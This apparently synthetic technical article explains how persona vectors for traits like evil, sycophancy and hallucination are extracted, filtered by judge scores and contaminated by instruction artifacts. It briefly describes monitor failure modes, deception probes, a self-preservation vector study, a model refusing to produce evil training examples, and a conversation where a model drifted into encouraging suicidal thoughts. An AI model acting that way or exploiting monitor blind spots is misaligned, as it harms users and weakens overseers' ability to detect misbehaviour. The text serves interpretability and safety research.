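# Filtering system-prompted responses by judged trait expression when extracting persona vectors

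## Background: trait directions, system prompts and judge models

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text) that tracks how strongly its text expresses a character trait. Researchers most often study evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, and later papers mostly follow their method. One system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) instructs the model to show the trait, and another instructs it to show the opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Most versions of the method also use a judge, another language model that scores each response, and drop the responses that didn't follow the prompt.

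### From a response to a point

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list and overwrites nothing. In the notation that Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use in *Steering at the Source*, one layer performs two additions:

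$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Here *h* is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's list of numbers separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a common test model in this research, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.

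Everything the model has computed about a token ends up in the same list of numbers, so topic, grammar and tone are mixed together. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, roughly estimated how much of this mixture relates to character. They built a set of directions that separate hundreds of characters a model can play, and found that these directions accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary assistant replies, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects content and syntax. Attention also carries information from the system prompt into the response, so the numbers at a response token depend on the instruction as well as on the words written so far.

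A reply of 200 tokens yields 200 such lists at every layer. To compare replies, researchers pick one layer, usually near the middle, and average its lists over the response tokens, leaving out the prompt tokens. The result is one list of 4,096 numbers, or one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. This averaging is crude, since a single cruel sentence in a long polite answer barely moves the point.

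### Difference in means

With every response reduced to a point, the persona vector is the average of one group minus the average of the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{r \in D_+} h(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{r \in D_-} h(r)$$

*D*₊ is the set of responses written under the positive prompt, which asks for the trait. *D*₋ is the set written under the negative prompt, which asks for its opposite, and *h*(*r*) is the point for response *r*. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) specifies averaging first over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so long and short responses count equally.

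Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers. Three responses written under the evil prompt are at (5, 3), (6, 5) and (7, 4), and their average is (6, 4). Three written under the kind prompt are at (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and their average is (2, 1). The difference in means is (4, 3), a vector of length 5 that points from the kind average to the evil average.

The model answers the same questions under both prompts, so a question about a lost wallet adds wallet-related activation to both averages. Subtracting one average from the other removes most of that activation and leaves whatever differs systematically between the groups.

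### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors, researchers use cosine similarity, which ignores length and measures only how far the directions agree:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means two arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For example, the arrow (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8 with an arrow along the first axis.

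Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. In two dimensions, a third of random pairs are at least that close, but in thousands of dimensions random pairs are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their typical cosine is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this is 0.011, the chance value Luikham (2026) gives in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Luikham compared instructed deception with deception nobody had asked for, found cosines of 0.519 for fabricated answers and 0.435 for omissions, and interpreted them as evidence of a shared component.

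That reading seems right, but it leaves much unexplained. At a cosine of 0.5, the shared part makes up only a quarter of each vector's squared length. The chance value is calculated for random directions, and persona vectors are not random, so a cosine above it shows that two vectors have something in common but not what they share.

Two vectors can have a modest cosine similarity and still affect a model in similar ways. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B separately from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. Every pairwise cosine was below 0.5. Yet each vector made the model's text more evil on test prompts in the other formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant.

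### What the vectors are for

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model toward the trait and a negative α away from it. In the toy example, adding half of (4, 3) to a kind response at (2, 1) moves it to (4, 2.5). In real models, the effect varies a lot by trait. Perin and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as hard as they could while keeping the average coherence score, the judge's rating of whether a response is intelligible and on topic, at 70 or above. On the judge's scale of 0 to 100, sycophancy rose from 3.60 to 63.86 and hallucination from 17.03 to 61.51, but evil rose only from 0.00 to 14.06. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapses under stronger steering, and that it collapses sooner when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one.

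Monitoring measures how far a response lies along the vector, a quantity called the projection, without changing the model. For the toy vector, the projection is 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second, which gives 7.2 for the average evil response and 2.2 for the average kind one. Lu and colleagues tracked a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress, using a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other roles. The projection drifted away from the assistant end turn by turn, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

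Developers can also apply this measurement to text they plan to train on, and consider removing examples that project far along the evil vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list this screening of unsafe training data among the established uses of such vectors.

What the vector tracks matters especially for monitoring and screening. A vector that contains something besides the trait may still steer the model as intended, but a detector that responds to that other component raises false alarms or misses the trait.

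### Three traits and how a judge scores them

Izawa and colleagues print the working definitions in full. They define evil as actively pursuing harm, manipulation and suffering "out of malice and hatred", using deception and cruelty. Carelessly dangerous advice does not meet that definition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give an example of an evil answer to the question of what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet. It begins, "Take the cash and return only the empty wallet".

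Sycophancy means putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement, and shifting one's stated views to match the user's even where accuracy suffers.

Hallucination here means that a model fabricates facts or details to seem knowledgeable when it is unsure. This is narrower than the everyday use of the term for any confident error by an AI. Some later definitions omit the motive. For example, *SYNC* (2026) describes inventing checkable details, such as names and dates, and asserting them as settled fact.

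The judge model, often GPT-4.1-mini, also receives these definitions. For evil, the judge's prompt template contains the definition, the user's question and the model's response. The judge is told to reply with a trait score from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), or with the word REFUSAL if the model declined to answer. The template has no slot for the system prompt, so the judge doesn't see it when rating the response.

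### Instructions and conduct

Izawa and colleagues reproduce matched pairs of positive and negative system prompts. For evil, the positive prompts begin by calling the model an evil assistant, and the negative prompts begin by calling it a helpful assistant. One positive prompt ends with "Show malice in your answers", while the paired negative prompt asks for responses that are ethical, helpful and focused on human wellbeing.

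A model told to be evil thus differs from a model told to be kind in both its instructions and its conduct. Difference in means captures both, because it records whatever separates the two groups. In the toy example, suppose the first number rises only with the cruelty of the text, and the second only with the presence of an instruction to be cruel. Much of the length of the vector (4, 3) then comes from the instruction. A harmless response written under the evil prompt, at (2, 4), has a projection of 4.0, against 2.2 for the average kind response, so a monitor would register a rise in evil even though the text contains none. Real activations have no labeled axes, so nobody can read off the two parts directly.

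*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) provides direct evidence that a system prompt affects a model's activations beyond its effect on the words of the response. Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write a response under a steering prompt, ran the same response through the model again without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. If the activations depended only on the words of the response, the difference would be zero at every token. For sycophantic responses from Llama-3.2-3B, it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Heyman and Vandeputte treat this difference as the means by which the prompt causes the sycophancy, and some of it may well be the trait itself rather than an artifact. The subtraction does not show how much of the difference is unrelated to the trait.

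The usual controls also don't show whether a vector reflects the system prompts or the model's conduct. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their vectors with random directions and with vectors built from the same responses after shuffling the positive and negative labels. Both controls had almost no effect on trait scores, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. The size of the vector alone therefore does not explain its effect. But shuffling the labels removes the difference in prompts and the difference in conduct at the same time, so the real vector could reflect either one.

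The problem matters in practice because deployed models that misbehave usually do so without being told to. Luikham argues that spontaneous deception is the kind that matters in use, and that much of the research studies instructed deception instead.

Models don't always follow their system prompts. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any positive examples when the word "evil" was in its system prompt. If a model complies only some of the time, some of its responses to the evil prompts will be kind, and labeling responses by prompt alone would count them as evil.

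The proposed remedy is the trait filter, which keeps a response to the positive prompt only if its trait score is high, and a response to the negative prompt only if its score is low. *Persona Matters* (2026) and Perin and colleagues both build their vectors from responses that passed such a check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues claim that difference in means requires filtering to recover a meaningful direction.

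## How responses are elicited, judged and kept

The effect of the trait filter depends on the other steps in the extraction procedure. Perin and colleagues describe a complete version, which they adopted from Chen and colleagues. For each trait, they use five positive prompts, five negative prompts and 20 questions. They sample ten responses to every combination of prompt and question, which gives 1,000 responses from the positive prompts and 1,000 from the negative ones before filtering.

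### Writing the prompts and questions

A researcher gives a strong language model the name of a trait and a short description, and the model writes everything else. Lu and colleagues, who built vectors for 240 traits in *The Assistant Axis*, print the full template for this step. It specifies five pairs of opposing instructions, 40 questions and a scoring prompt for the judge. In the template's sample pair, for impoliteness, one instruction calls for harsh responses and the other for responses that stay polite even when the model gives its true opinion.

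The questions must give the model a chance to express the trait without asking for it outright. For empathy, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used a question about how to support a friend who has unexpectedly lost a job. The positive prompt told the model to respond with compassion, and the negative prompt told it to stick to the facts and dismiss the person's feelings.

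The wording of the system prompt can determine whether the model complies. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, tried three kinds of prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using pairs of opposite traits such as joyful and miserable. When the prompt named only the trait, the model gave too few usable responses for the harmful trait in 18 of the 54 pairs that had one. This problem disappeared when the prompt also named a fictional character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. With this fix, however, the responses for the two traits also differ in which characters the model was playing.

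### Sampling and scoring

Perin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so ten responses to the same prompt differ. Other teams sampled less. Karny and colleagues took one response for each of 400 combinations, and Geng and colleagues took 150 responses for each trait in a pair.

The judge scores each response once for the trait and once for coherence, which makes 4,000 scores per trait in Perin and colleagues' version. Researchers can take the first whole number in the judge's reply as the score, or they can use the probabilities that the judge model assigns to different numbers. Geng and colleagues average the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighting each by its probability. If the judge gave 80 a probability of 0.6 and 90 a probability of 0.4, the score would be 84. If it gave 20 and 80 a probability of 0.5 each,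 the score would be 50, even though neither number is close to 50.

Refusals need a separate rule because the judge usually labels them REFUSAL instead of giving a number that can be compared with a cut-off. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explicitly discard refusals. Geng and colleagues' prompt has no refusal option. The judge scores every response on a scale from one trait to its opposite, with 50 as neutral, so a refusal presumably scores near the middle or toward the harmless end.

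### One question through the filter

Write *s*(*r*) for the trait score of response *r* and *c*(*r*) for its coherence score. The usual rule, as Perin and colleagues state it, is:

$$D_+ = \{\, r \text{ from a positive prompt} : s(r) \ge 50,\; c(r) \ge 50 \,\}$$

$$D_- = \{\, r \text{ from a negative prompt} : s(r) < 50,\; c(r) \ge 50 \,\}$$

Suppose the trait is evil and the question is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. The responses and scores below are invented.

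| System prompt | Response | Trait score | Coherence score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Keep the money, then help them search and enjoy the panic. | 94 | 96 | Kept |
| Evil | I can't help with taking someone else's property. | REFUSAL | 93 | Dropped |
| Evil | Return it today with everything still inside. | 0 | 97 | Dropped |
| Evil | Wallet burn the neighbor cash cash laugh burn. | 70 | 10 | Dropped |
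| Kind | Take it back right away and let them count the cash. | 0 | 98 | Kept |

The third response is a good example of a kind answer, but the filter doesn't move it to the negative group. Perin and colleagues specify that they label each response by its prompt and use the judge's scores only to remove responses that don't follow it. After filtering, every response in *D*₊ still comes from a prompt with instructions to be evil, and every response in *D*₋ from a prompt with instructions to be the opposite, so the two groups' instructions differ as much as before.

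If filtering leaves one group empty, no vector can be computed. Zeng and colleagues had this problem when gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil assistant, so they used an evil vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran into a related limit when they looked for persona vectors in partially trained models. A model that can't yet write fluently can't produce responses that pass the filter, so their method would miss any persona vector that forms before the model becomes fluent.

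### Recording activations

Researchers usually save only the text when they sample responses. After filtering, they run the surviving responses through the model again and record the activations. In this second pass, the model processes the finished response as given instead of choosing tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes this procedure for an altruism vector in Qwen2.5-7B. The activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so the second pass produces the same activations as the first, apart from rounding, as long as the text before the response is the same. Karny and colleagues instead saved activations during the first pass and discarded those of rejected responses, which should lead to the same vector.

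The second pass normally includes the system prompt before the response. Perin and colleagues give a formula in which the model processes the prompt and response joined together, and Bhalla and colleagues state that the pass covers the system message, the user's question and the assistant's response. Only the response tokens are averaged, but the system prompt still influences their activations through attention. Heyman and Vandeputte left the system prompt out of the second pass for their comparison.

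The model that supplies the activations can be different from the one that wrote the responses. Lu and colleagues took responses in which the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B played various characters, and passed them through the base version, which has had no training as an assistant. They computed the main directions along which the characters differed in each version. The top three directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions. So these directions depend heavily on the text being processed, and much less on whether the model would have written it.

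### Which tokens to average

Most versions of the recipe average over all response tokens. In the example with two numbers per token, suppose the evil response to the wallet question has four tokens, at (4, 3), (8, 4), (7, 5) and (5, 4). Their average is (6, 4). If the kind response averages (2, 1), subtracting it gives (4, 3), the same toy vector as before. Neither average includes the refused response. In practice, each side of the subtraction is an average over hundreds of responses.

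Averaging over the response tokens is one of several options. *Persona Matters* computes three versions of each vector, from the average over the response tokens, the average over the prompt tokens and the last prompt token alone, and uses the response average. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also considers the first response token, but uses the last prompt token in all its experiments, on the grounds that it reflects the model's state before it starts writing.

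The filter does much less at that position. No response exists yet at the last prompt token, so the activations there depend only on the system prompt and the question. If a researcher samples ten responses to the same combination, all ten have identical activations at this token. Let *k*(*x*) be the number of responses to combination *x* that pass the filter, and *h*(*x*) the activations at the last prompt token. The average for the positive group is then:

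$$\bar{h}_+ = \frac{\sum_x k(x)\,h(x)}{\sum_x k(x)}$$

The filter can only change how much each combination counts in the average. If the same number of responses passes for every combination, the average is the same as it would be without the filter. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so each combination yields one response and the filter only determines which combinations stay. About 200 remained per condition. A filtered vector from this position is very close to a purely prompted vector, whose examples are labeled by the prompt alone.

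### Choosing a layer

A single pass records activations at every layer, so the method yields one vector per layer, and researchers choose among them afterwards. Perin and colleagues steer at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Persona Matters* uses one layer near the middle of each model for all traits.

The evidence for these choices is uneven. Geng and colleagues compared how traits relate to each other in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with how they relate in human ratings of fictional characters, and the match was best at layer 20 for all three kinds of prompts. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, also chose layer 20, for a vector that tracks self-preservation. They compared five layers by how far apart safe and risky responses lay along the vector. In Qwen3-8B, the summed distance between the responses rose from 1.04 at layer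 4 to 15.70 at layer 20. This is weak support for layer 20, because activations generally grow larger in later layers, which would tend to increase the distances too.

### Other filter rules

The cut-offs differ from paper to paper, and so does what a reader can assume about the responses behind a vector.

| Source | Rule for positive prompts | Rule for negative prompts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
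| Perin and colleagues | Trait score of at least 50 | Trait score below 50 | Every response is on the correct side of 50 |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | At least 50 | Below 50, and the matching positive response must also pass | The same, with an equal mix of questions in both groups |
| Lu, Fang and colleagues, *Survive at All Costs* | Above 50 | No cut-off stated | Only the positive group is sure to fit its prompts |
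| Geng and colleagues | Above 70 for one trait | Below 30 for its opposite | Scores in opposite groups are more than 40 points apart |
| Lu and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis* | At least ten positive responses score 50 points above their negative partners | Same rule | The prompts can produce a strong contrast |
| *Persona Matters* | At least 50 | At least 50 | Unclear for the negative group |

The usual rule does not guarantee any gap in scores between the groups. A response that scores 50 under the evil prompt and one that scores 49 under the kind prompt both pass. The rule also does not guarantee that the negative responses show the opposite of the trait. On the usual scale, 0 means the trait is absent, so a bland answer passes as easily as a warm one. Karny and colleagues use nearly the same cut-offs but describe no coherence check, and without one a garbled response can pass if the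 judge detects the trait in it.

Geng and colleagues solve both problems with stricter cut-offs. Their scale runs from one trait to its opposite, so a score below 30 means the judge found the opposite trait in the response. The filter discards responses with scores in the middle. They also drop a pair of traits unless each trait has at least ten passing responses.

*Persona Vectors in Games* keeps or drops responses in pairs, each made up of a positive and a negative response to the same question. The subtraction cancels a question's topic only if the question is equally common in both groups. Suppose a model follows the evil prompt on most questions but refuses whenever the question involves children. Under the usual rule, those questions would be dropped from the positive group but stay in the negative one, and the vector would partly point away from the topic of children. Filtering in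 pairs prevents this, but it also discards a usable negative response whenever the positive one fails.

*Survive at All Costs* gives a cut-off only for positive prompts. It states that all other settings follow the original pipeline, so Lu, Fang and colleagues may have filtered the negative side as well. If they did not, responses that showed self-preservation despite instructions against it would have stayed in the negative group. How much a negative cut-off matters probably depends on the trait. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows no evil but some hallucination, so a negative cut-off would probably remove more responses for hallucination than for evil.

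*The Assistant Axis* requires a gap of at least 50 points between the scores of the positive and negative responses, but it uses this test to select traits. It keeps a trait if at least ten "system prompt pairs" pass. Lu and colleagues wrote only five pairs of system prompts per trait, so a pair here must mean two responses to the same question under opposing prompts. They generated 2,400 responses on each side, so ten is a very low bar, and all 240 traits went into the later analysis. As a test of individual pairs, the rule looks like the strictest of all. Scores run from 0 to 100, so a pair can pass only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one at most 50. Every passing pair therefore has a wide gap and also meets the usual rule, except when the negative response scores exactly 50. But the appendix mentions no step that removes the failing pairs before averaging.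 If those pairs stayed in, the trait vectors are much closer to purely prompted vectors than they would be if every pair had to meet the 50-point gap.

For their character vectors, the same researchers did filter individual responses. The judge sorted each response into full role-play, partial role-play or none. They discarded responses with no role-play and computed separate vectors for the other two groups, so a character such as the robot could have both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector.

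*Persona Matters* requires a response to score at least 50 for both "trait manifestation" and coherence. The paper states this rule once for both the positive and negative groups, and doesn't say how the judge scored the negative group. The judge probably scored those responses for the opposite trait, since the paper names one for each trait, such as "good" for evil and "candid" for sycophantic. The rule would then be stricter than the usual one for the negative group, because an answer that merely lacked evil would fail. If the judge instead scored the original trait, the negative group would contain only responses that showed the trait although their prompt demanded the opposite. For evil, that would leave almost nothing. It would also be hard to reconcile with the paper's results, in which models steered toward evil graded student answers more harshly and models steered the other way graded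 more leniently. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* has the same ambiguity, since its cut-off of 50 for "trait alignment" could refer to the trait itself or to whatever the prompt asked for.

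## What counts as an instruction-following artifact

An instruction artifact is any part of a persona vector that comes from the model being instructed rather than from the trait. There are at least five kinds, and the trait filter can only act on those that show up in the response. Using opposing prompts also removes some artifacts, because anything both prompts add equally to the activations cancels out when one set is subtracted from the other.

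| Artifact | Do opposing prompts cancel it? | Can a judge who reads only the response detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed compliance: refusals and bland answers in the positive group | No, the failures fall mostly on one side | Yes |
| Unusual-instruction state: a general change in the model whenever it has a strange instruction to follow | Only if both prompts are equally strange | Hardly ever |
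| Prompt content: the meaning of the prompt, which attention carries into the response's activations | No, the two contents are opposites | No |
| Performance: an exaggerated version of the trait | Only if both sides overact | Yes, but overacting tends to raise the trait score |
| Style: length, vocabulary or format that follows the prompt's wording | Only where the two prompts share it | In principle, but the usual judge doesn't score it |

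### Failed compliance

If responses are labeled only by their system prompt, the positive average includes refusals and kind answers written under the evil prompt. These dilute the trait in the average but don't remove the effect of the instruction. The negative prompt describes roughly what the model would do anyway, so there are few failures under it to balance those under the evil prompt.

Compliance also comes in degrees. *The Assistant Axis* used a partial role-play label for responses in which the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. A single cut-off at 50 reduces this range to a yes or no.

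The trait filter was designed to handle this artifact, and some indirect evidence suggests that it does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked the retention rate for positive prompts during OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Filtered vectors from stages with low retention rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later stages. This would be expected if the filter removes failed responses well, but also if those responses did little harm to begin with.

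### The state of following an unusual instruction

Prompts that tell a model to be evil, to be a pirate or to adore ravens all take it out of its ordinary role. Some of the resulting change in activations may be the same whatever the prompt asks for.

Lu and colleagues found such a pattern among their character vectors. The direction along which the characters differed most had bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The model's default assistant character was almost at the edge of the range. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the main direction again separated assistant-like traits, such as calm and methodical, from traits such as flippant and bitter. An evil vector therefore probably includes a good deal of distance from the default assistant. Some of that distance belongs in the vector, since an evil model is unlike the default one.

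Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, measured the overlap between traits more directly. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B system prompts such as "You love ravens", with "You are a helpful assistant" as the neutral control. The 16 traits were eight rare animals and eight emotions. The models then had to continue lists that contained no words, such as lists of three-digit numbers. Afterwards Kim and Choi ran the same finished answers through the model under different system prompts, so that the text was constant and only the prompt changed. For trait *t*, the raw difference in average activations is:

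$$\Delta h(t) = h(t) - h(\text{neutral})$$

These raw differences had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.96 with the raw differences for other traits. A vector for loving ravens, in other words, was to a large extent also a vector for loving snails. To isolate what was specific to one trait, Kim and Choi subtracted the difference for another trait *t′* from the same group:

$$u = \Delta h(t) - \Delta h(t') = h(t) - h(t')$$

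The neutral prompt drops out of the result, leaving a direct contrast between two unusual prompts. The usual recipe for persona vectors also contrasts two prompts, so in principle it could also remove the shared part. But the negative prompts that Izawa and colleagues reproduce begin by calling the model a helpful assistant, which is very close to Kim and Choi's neutral control. An evil vector made with those prompts may therefore look more like the raw difference than like *u*. This is an inference from the wording of the prompts, and it would be easy to test with a negative prompt as odd as the positive one.

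The shared part also made up between 77% and 95% of the reproducible change in the models' output, depending on the format of the list. Prompts to love something, to think about it often and to hate it produced similar changes in activations, with cosines of 0.81 to 0.89, which suggests a general effect of having a target to attend to. But for number lists in Qwen3-4B, a prompt about love with no target produced 81% of the shared part, while a hate prompt produced only 45% and its effect pointed in a noticeably different direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, any prompt with a target was enough to produce the shared part, whatever the attitude toward the target. So the shared part may not be a single "instructed" state that every model has.

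A judge would almost certainly miss this effect. One sign of it was that the models followed list patterns less strictly, with steadily rising or falling continuations becoming 2 to 3 percentage points less common. Kim and Choi could detect this drop because they compared thousands of answers, but it isn't visible in any single answer.

There is also evidence that persona vectors don't depend on a special state of obeying system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from base models, which aren't trained to follow such prompts, by having them continue a third-person description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm"). The resulting vectors still steered the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-3-7B. Their effect can't have come from a habit of obedience, because the base model hadn't learned one yet. But the base model was still continuing a description of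 a strange character, so the vectors may reflect a broader state of playing someone unusual.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Siqi Zeng (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favor its system prompt when the user's message contradicted it, but the resulting vector had a different effect. The model obeyed majority opinion much more readily than system prompts, so Zeng subtracted the average activation for system–user conflicts from the average for conflicts between a majority and a minority. In the case studies, one role asked for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. Steering shortened the answers whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following in general. However, a vector that only shortened answers would have had the same effect on this task, so this is weak evidence for a general instruction-following direction.

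### The prompt's own content

Because response tokens attend to the system prompt, even a harmless answer to an evil prompt can have information about malice in its activations. Kim and Choi tested how much the answers depended on this route. In number lists, blocking attention from the answer to the prompt removed 84% of the trait's excess shift, their measure of the change that the trait prompt caused. Similarly, a supplementary table shows 19% of the effect remaining when all such routes were blocked. Blocking any single route left at least 91%, so the information evidently travels along many paths at once. Blocking only the trait word, such as "raven", also left much of the signal, because the word's meaning had already spread to other parts of the prompt, including the question.

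The 84% figure doesn't estimate how much of an evil vector is artifact. A model that obeys its system prompt has to get the trait from the prompt, so part of what disappeared was presumably the preference itself. Number lists are also an extreme case, because they contain hardly any trace of the trait and nearly all of it has to come from the prompt. An answer that recommends stealing the cash expresses evil in its own words, and later tokens can draw on those. Kim and Choi also used a neutral prompt as their control rather than an opposing one, and their traits were animals and emotions. Something similar probably happens with evil and sycophancy, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

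Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give an example of information that is unavailable to a judge. They took simple factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserted them as the model's response under two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. A judge without access to the system prompt would have to give both copies the same score, because the words are identical.

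Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception in separate tests, compared with 2.5% for the set of facts and 2.7% for the layer. With the default prompts, performance ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to worse than guessing on another, where the model had been pressured to lie about facts it could otherwise state correctly.

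Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, but their design can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the probes respond to the idea of deception in the prompt. The simpler explanation better fits earlier work they cite, in which similar probes flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. The probes are trained classifiers rather than differences in means, but both methods start from the same contrast in activations.

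Opposing prompts make this artifact larger because a prompt about malice and a prompt about kindness put opposite content into the context, and the subtraction preserves that difference.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove prompt content. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each token's activation from the positive data with the most similar activation from the negative data, then subtracts one from the other. This is meant to cancel information about the token itself and keep the difference in context. That context includes the prompt as well as earlier words of the response, so the procedure may preserve what someone worried about instruction artifacts would want to remove.

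Prompt content can also influence behavior in ways that look like the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) extracted vectors at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, from prompts such as "My favorite color is emerald." They added each vector to the model and recorded which preferences it strengthened. Separately, they trained copies of the model on unrelated text, such as numbers, written under the same prompts, and recorded which preferences the copies acquired. The two patterns correlated at 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and Zhong first subtracted averages across the whole table of traits to remove effects common to all of them, which serves much the same purpose as Kim and Choi's subtraction of a single other trait. A vector that captures only the prompt's effect can thus carry specific information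 about a preference, so not all such content is noise.

### Performance

A model can comply with an evil system prompt by giving harmful advice in an ordinary tone, or by playing a villain who gloats and announces how wicked the plan is. If most responses in the positive group play a villain, the vector will partly track melodrama, and a monitor that uses it may miss a model that does harm in an ordinary tone.

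Some of this probably comes from the prompts, since "Show malice in your answers" is a request for a display of malice. But steering can also produce theatrical text without any such instruction. Lu and colleagues found that pushing models far from the default assistant often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical way.

When Kim and Choi banned all numbers, the model with the anger prompt couldn't continue its list as asked. Instead, it named its trait outright, writing words such as "Anger" and "Revenge", and at one point it quoted its own instruction. Anger words appeared in 3.3% of its answers, compared with less than 0.1% for neutral prompts. This was a stress test with an impossible task, but it shows that a model can talk about a trait without acting on it.

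The opposing prompt would cancel the theatrical element only if it produced equally theatrical responses, but a prompt for a helpful, ethical assistant mostly produces ordinary assistant prose.

The judge can detect overacting, but the scoring scale doesn't penalize it. Because malice is part of the definition of evil, an answer that recommends keeping the money and enjoying the neighbor's panic fits the definition better than one that only recommends keeping the money. If either answer fails the cut-off, it will probably be the second. The trait filter may make this artifact worse, because it can raise the proportion of exaggerated responses in the positive group.

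### Style and wording

Contrasting prompts usually differ in more than the trait. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the differences that can end up in a steering vector. In one pair from *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), for example, the positive prompt assigns a role ("Respond like a strategic planner") and the negative prompt forbids an activity ("Do not plan or outline"). If the positive prompt leads to numbered lists and the negative one to loose paragraphs, the vector will include a direction for numbered lists.

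Averaging over several pairs of prompts reduces the effect of quirks in any one pair's wording, but not the effect of differences that all the pairs share. In Karny and colleagues' example for empathy, the positive prompt mentions compassion and genuine care, and most other ways of asking for empathy would encourage the same warm vocabulary. A judge could check for such vocabulary or count the words in a response, but the usual judge scores only the trait and coherence, so nothing in the filter balances style between the groups.

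Style may be a large part of what persona vectors control. Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to three in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Within each model, the same heads mattered for all six traits they studied, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering only these heads substantially raised trait scores. Izawa and colleagues report that the heads mainly change style, with little effect on factual content or instruction following. Steering them may raise trait scores because the judge recognizes traits largely by their style, in which case its scores don't clearly separate the two either. Sharing heads doesn't make the traits the same, since the heads could carry a different direction for each trait.

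In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) knowingly left the wording of instructions in a vector. In affective priming, a method from psychology, people write about a memory to bring on a feeling and then answer questions. Fan wanted to know whether a vector could replace the writing task when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simulates the participants. The gratitude vector was the difference in means between 249 texts by real people about a time they felt grateful and 257 about their morning routine. A second vector contrasted memories of lacking control with memories of having it.

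Each average covered every token, including the instruction telling the participant what to write about. Fan states that the resulting direction mixes feeling, topic and the wording of the instruction, and defends this because the real writing task mixes them too. The study tested whether the vector could stand in for the task, which didn't require a pure gratitude direction.

The mixture was easy to detect. For both vectors, a classifier using activations told the two sets of texts apart perfectly at all 14 layers Fan examined. Fan also tried a classifier that used only the words the participants wrote, without the instructions. It was again perfect for gratitude, which is unsurprising because one group wrote about kindness and the other about breakfast. For lack of control, it reached 77%. The instructions probably account for some of the gap between 77% and 100%, though activations also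 contain more information than a list of words does.

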